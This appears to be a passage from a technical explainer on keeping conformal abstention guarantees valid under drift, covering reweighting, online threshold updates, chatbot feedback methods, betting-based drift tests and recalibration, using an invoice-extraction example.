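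Reweighting needs no new correctness labels, only a sample of recent inputs to estimate the weights. But it assumes that scores and errors for a given kind of input are the same as before. Hennhöfer and colleagues also stress that the calibration data must cover every kind of input that now occurs. If the calibration set contains no handwritten invoices, no weights can make up for their absence. The guarantee is also no longer exact when the weights are estimated. And reweighting can't correct for an updated extractor, because the invoices haven't changed and all the weights equal 1.

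### Updating the threshold from feedback

An online method adjusts the threshold after every record. Gibbs and Candès proposed a well-known method of this kind in 2021. For the invoice company, a simple version would be

λ_new = λ_old − γ(loss − 0.05),

where γ is the step size and the loss is 1 for a released error and 0 otherwise. A released error tightens the threshold by 0.95γ, and every other record loosens it by 0.05γ, so the two balance at one released error in 20 records. The threshold can't fall indefinitely, because a system that releases nothing makes no errors and starts to loosen again. The long-run joint error rate therefore can't stay above 5%, whatever order the invoices come in and however they change.

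This requires a verdict on every released record, but the clerk sees only the withheld ones. Complaints from suppliers could provide the missing verdicts, but if suppliers report only half of the released errors, the rule settles at a true error rate of 10%.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for chatbots whose users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to each answer. The method keeps a weight for each of 1,000 candidate thresholds and picks one at random for each question, favoring those with higher weights. It applies feedback on an answer to every threshold that would have released that answer, so it learns much faster than if it updated only the threshold it used. It controls the error rate among the answers it releases, even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing the system's earlier decisions.

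The proven bound is loose. For a system that answers nearly every question, it guarantees with 90% confidence that the error rate is within one percentage point of the target only after about 1.6 million questions. In the experiments, the error rate came close to the target much sooner. In simulated conversations with a 10% target, the error rate among GPT-5.4's answers was about 11% after 15,000 rounds, compared with 19% without abstention. However, another language model gave feedback on every answer, which real users would not do.

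The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over the whole stream. Lee and colleagues mixed two question sets, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, in different proportions, again with a 10% target. When Natural Questions made up 20% of the stream, the overall error rate was 7% to 8%. When it made up 80%, the rate was 11% to 14%. In every mixture, about 16% to 21% of the answers to Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% for TriviaQA.

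### Drift tests

A drift test watches the scores and needs no labels. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe tests that work like a series of bets against exchangeability. The bettor starts with 1 unit and, after each record, multiplies the stake by εp^(ε−1), where p is the record's conformal p-value and ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the stake by 2.5 and one of 0.64 reduces it to five-eighths. Six p-values of 0.04 in a row raise it to 244. If the records are exchangeable, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. (This bound requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones, which reusing one fixed calibration set does not ensure.)

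This bet wins when scores rise. After the update in the opening example, the scores of some wrong records fell, which makes their p-values larger, so the company would also need a bet on large p-values. The share of released records rises only from 61% to 64%, and a simple test would need about 1,600 records to detect that reliably. If the update also pushed 30 correct records per 1,000 above the threshold, the share would stay at 61%.

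A drift test can also raise an alarm for a harmless change, such as a month with many invoices from one supplier. An alarm is a reason to check some records by hand, but it doesn't measure the error rate.

### Recalibrating

Recalibration makes the fewest assumptions about what changed. It requires only a fresh random sample of both released and withheld records, with a verdict on each, and that conditions stay the same until the next recalibration. On a fixed schedule, a change can go uncorrected for a long time. If the company processes 1,000 invoices a week and the update arrives just after a quarterly recalibration, about 390 extra errors reach the accounts before the next one.

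The company should therefore also recalibrate whenever it changes the model, judge, prompt, schema or settings. This takes little work if it has kept the calibration invoices and their correct values. It can run the invoices through the new system, and a program can label the new records by comparing their fields with the correct values. Only a new field or a new kind of invoice requires more work by hand. Rerunning a few of the stored invoices every day may also reveal when a provider has changed a model without notice.

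A new threshold restores the guarantee but doesn't make the score any better at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones. Under the normal assumption used earlier, the update in the opening example lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.71. Recalibration would bring the joint error rate back from 8% to 5%, but abstention would rise from 36% to about 52%, compared with 39% before the update.
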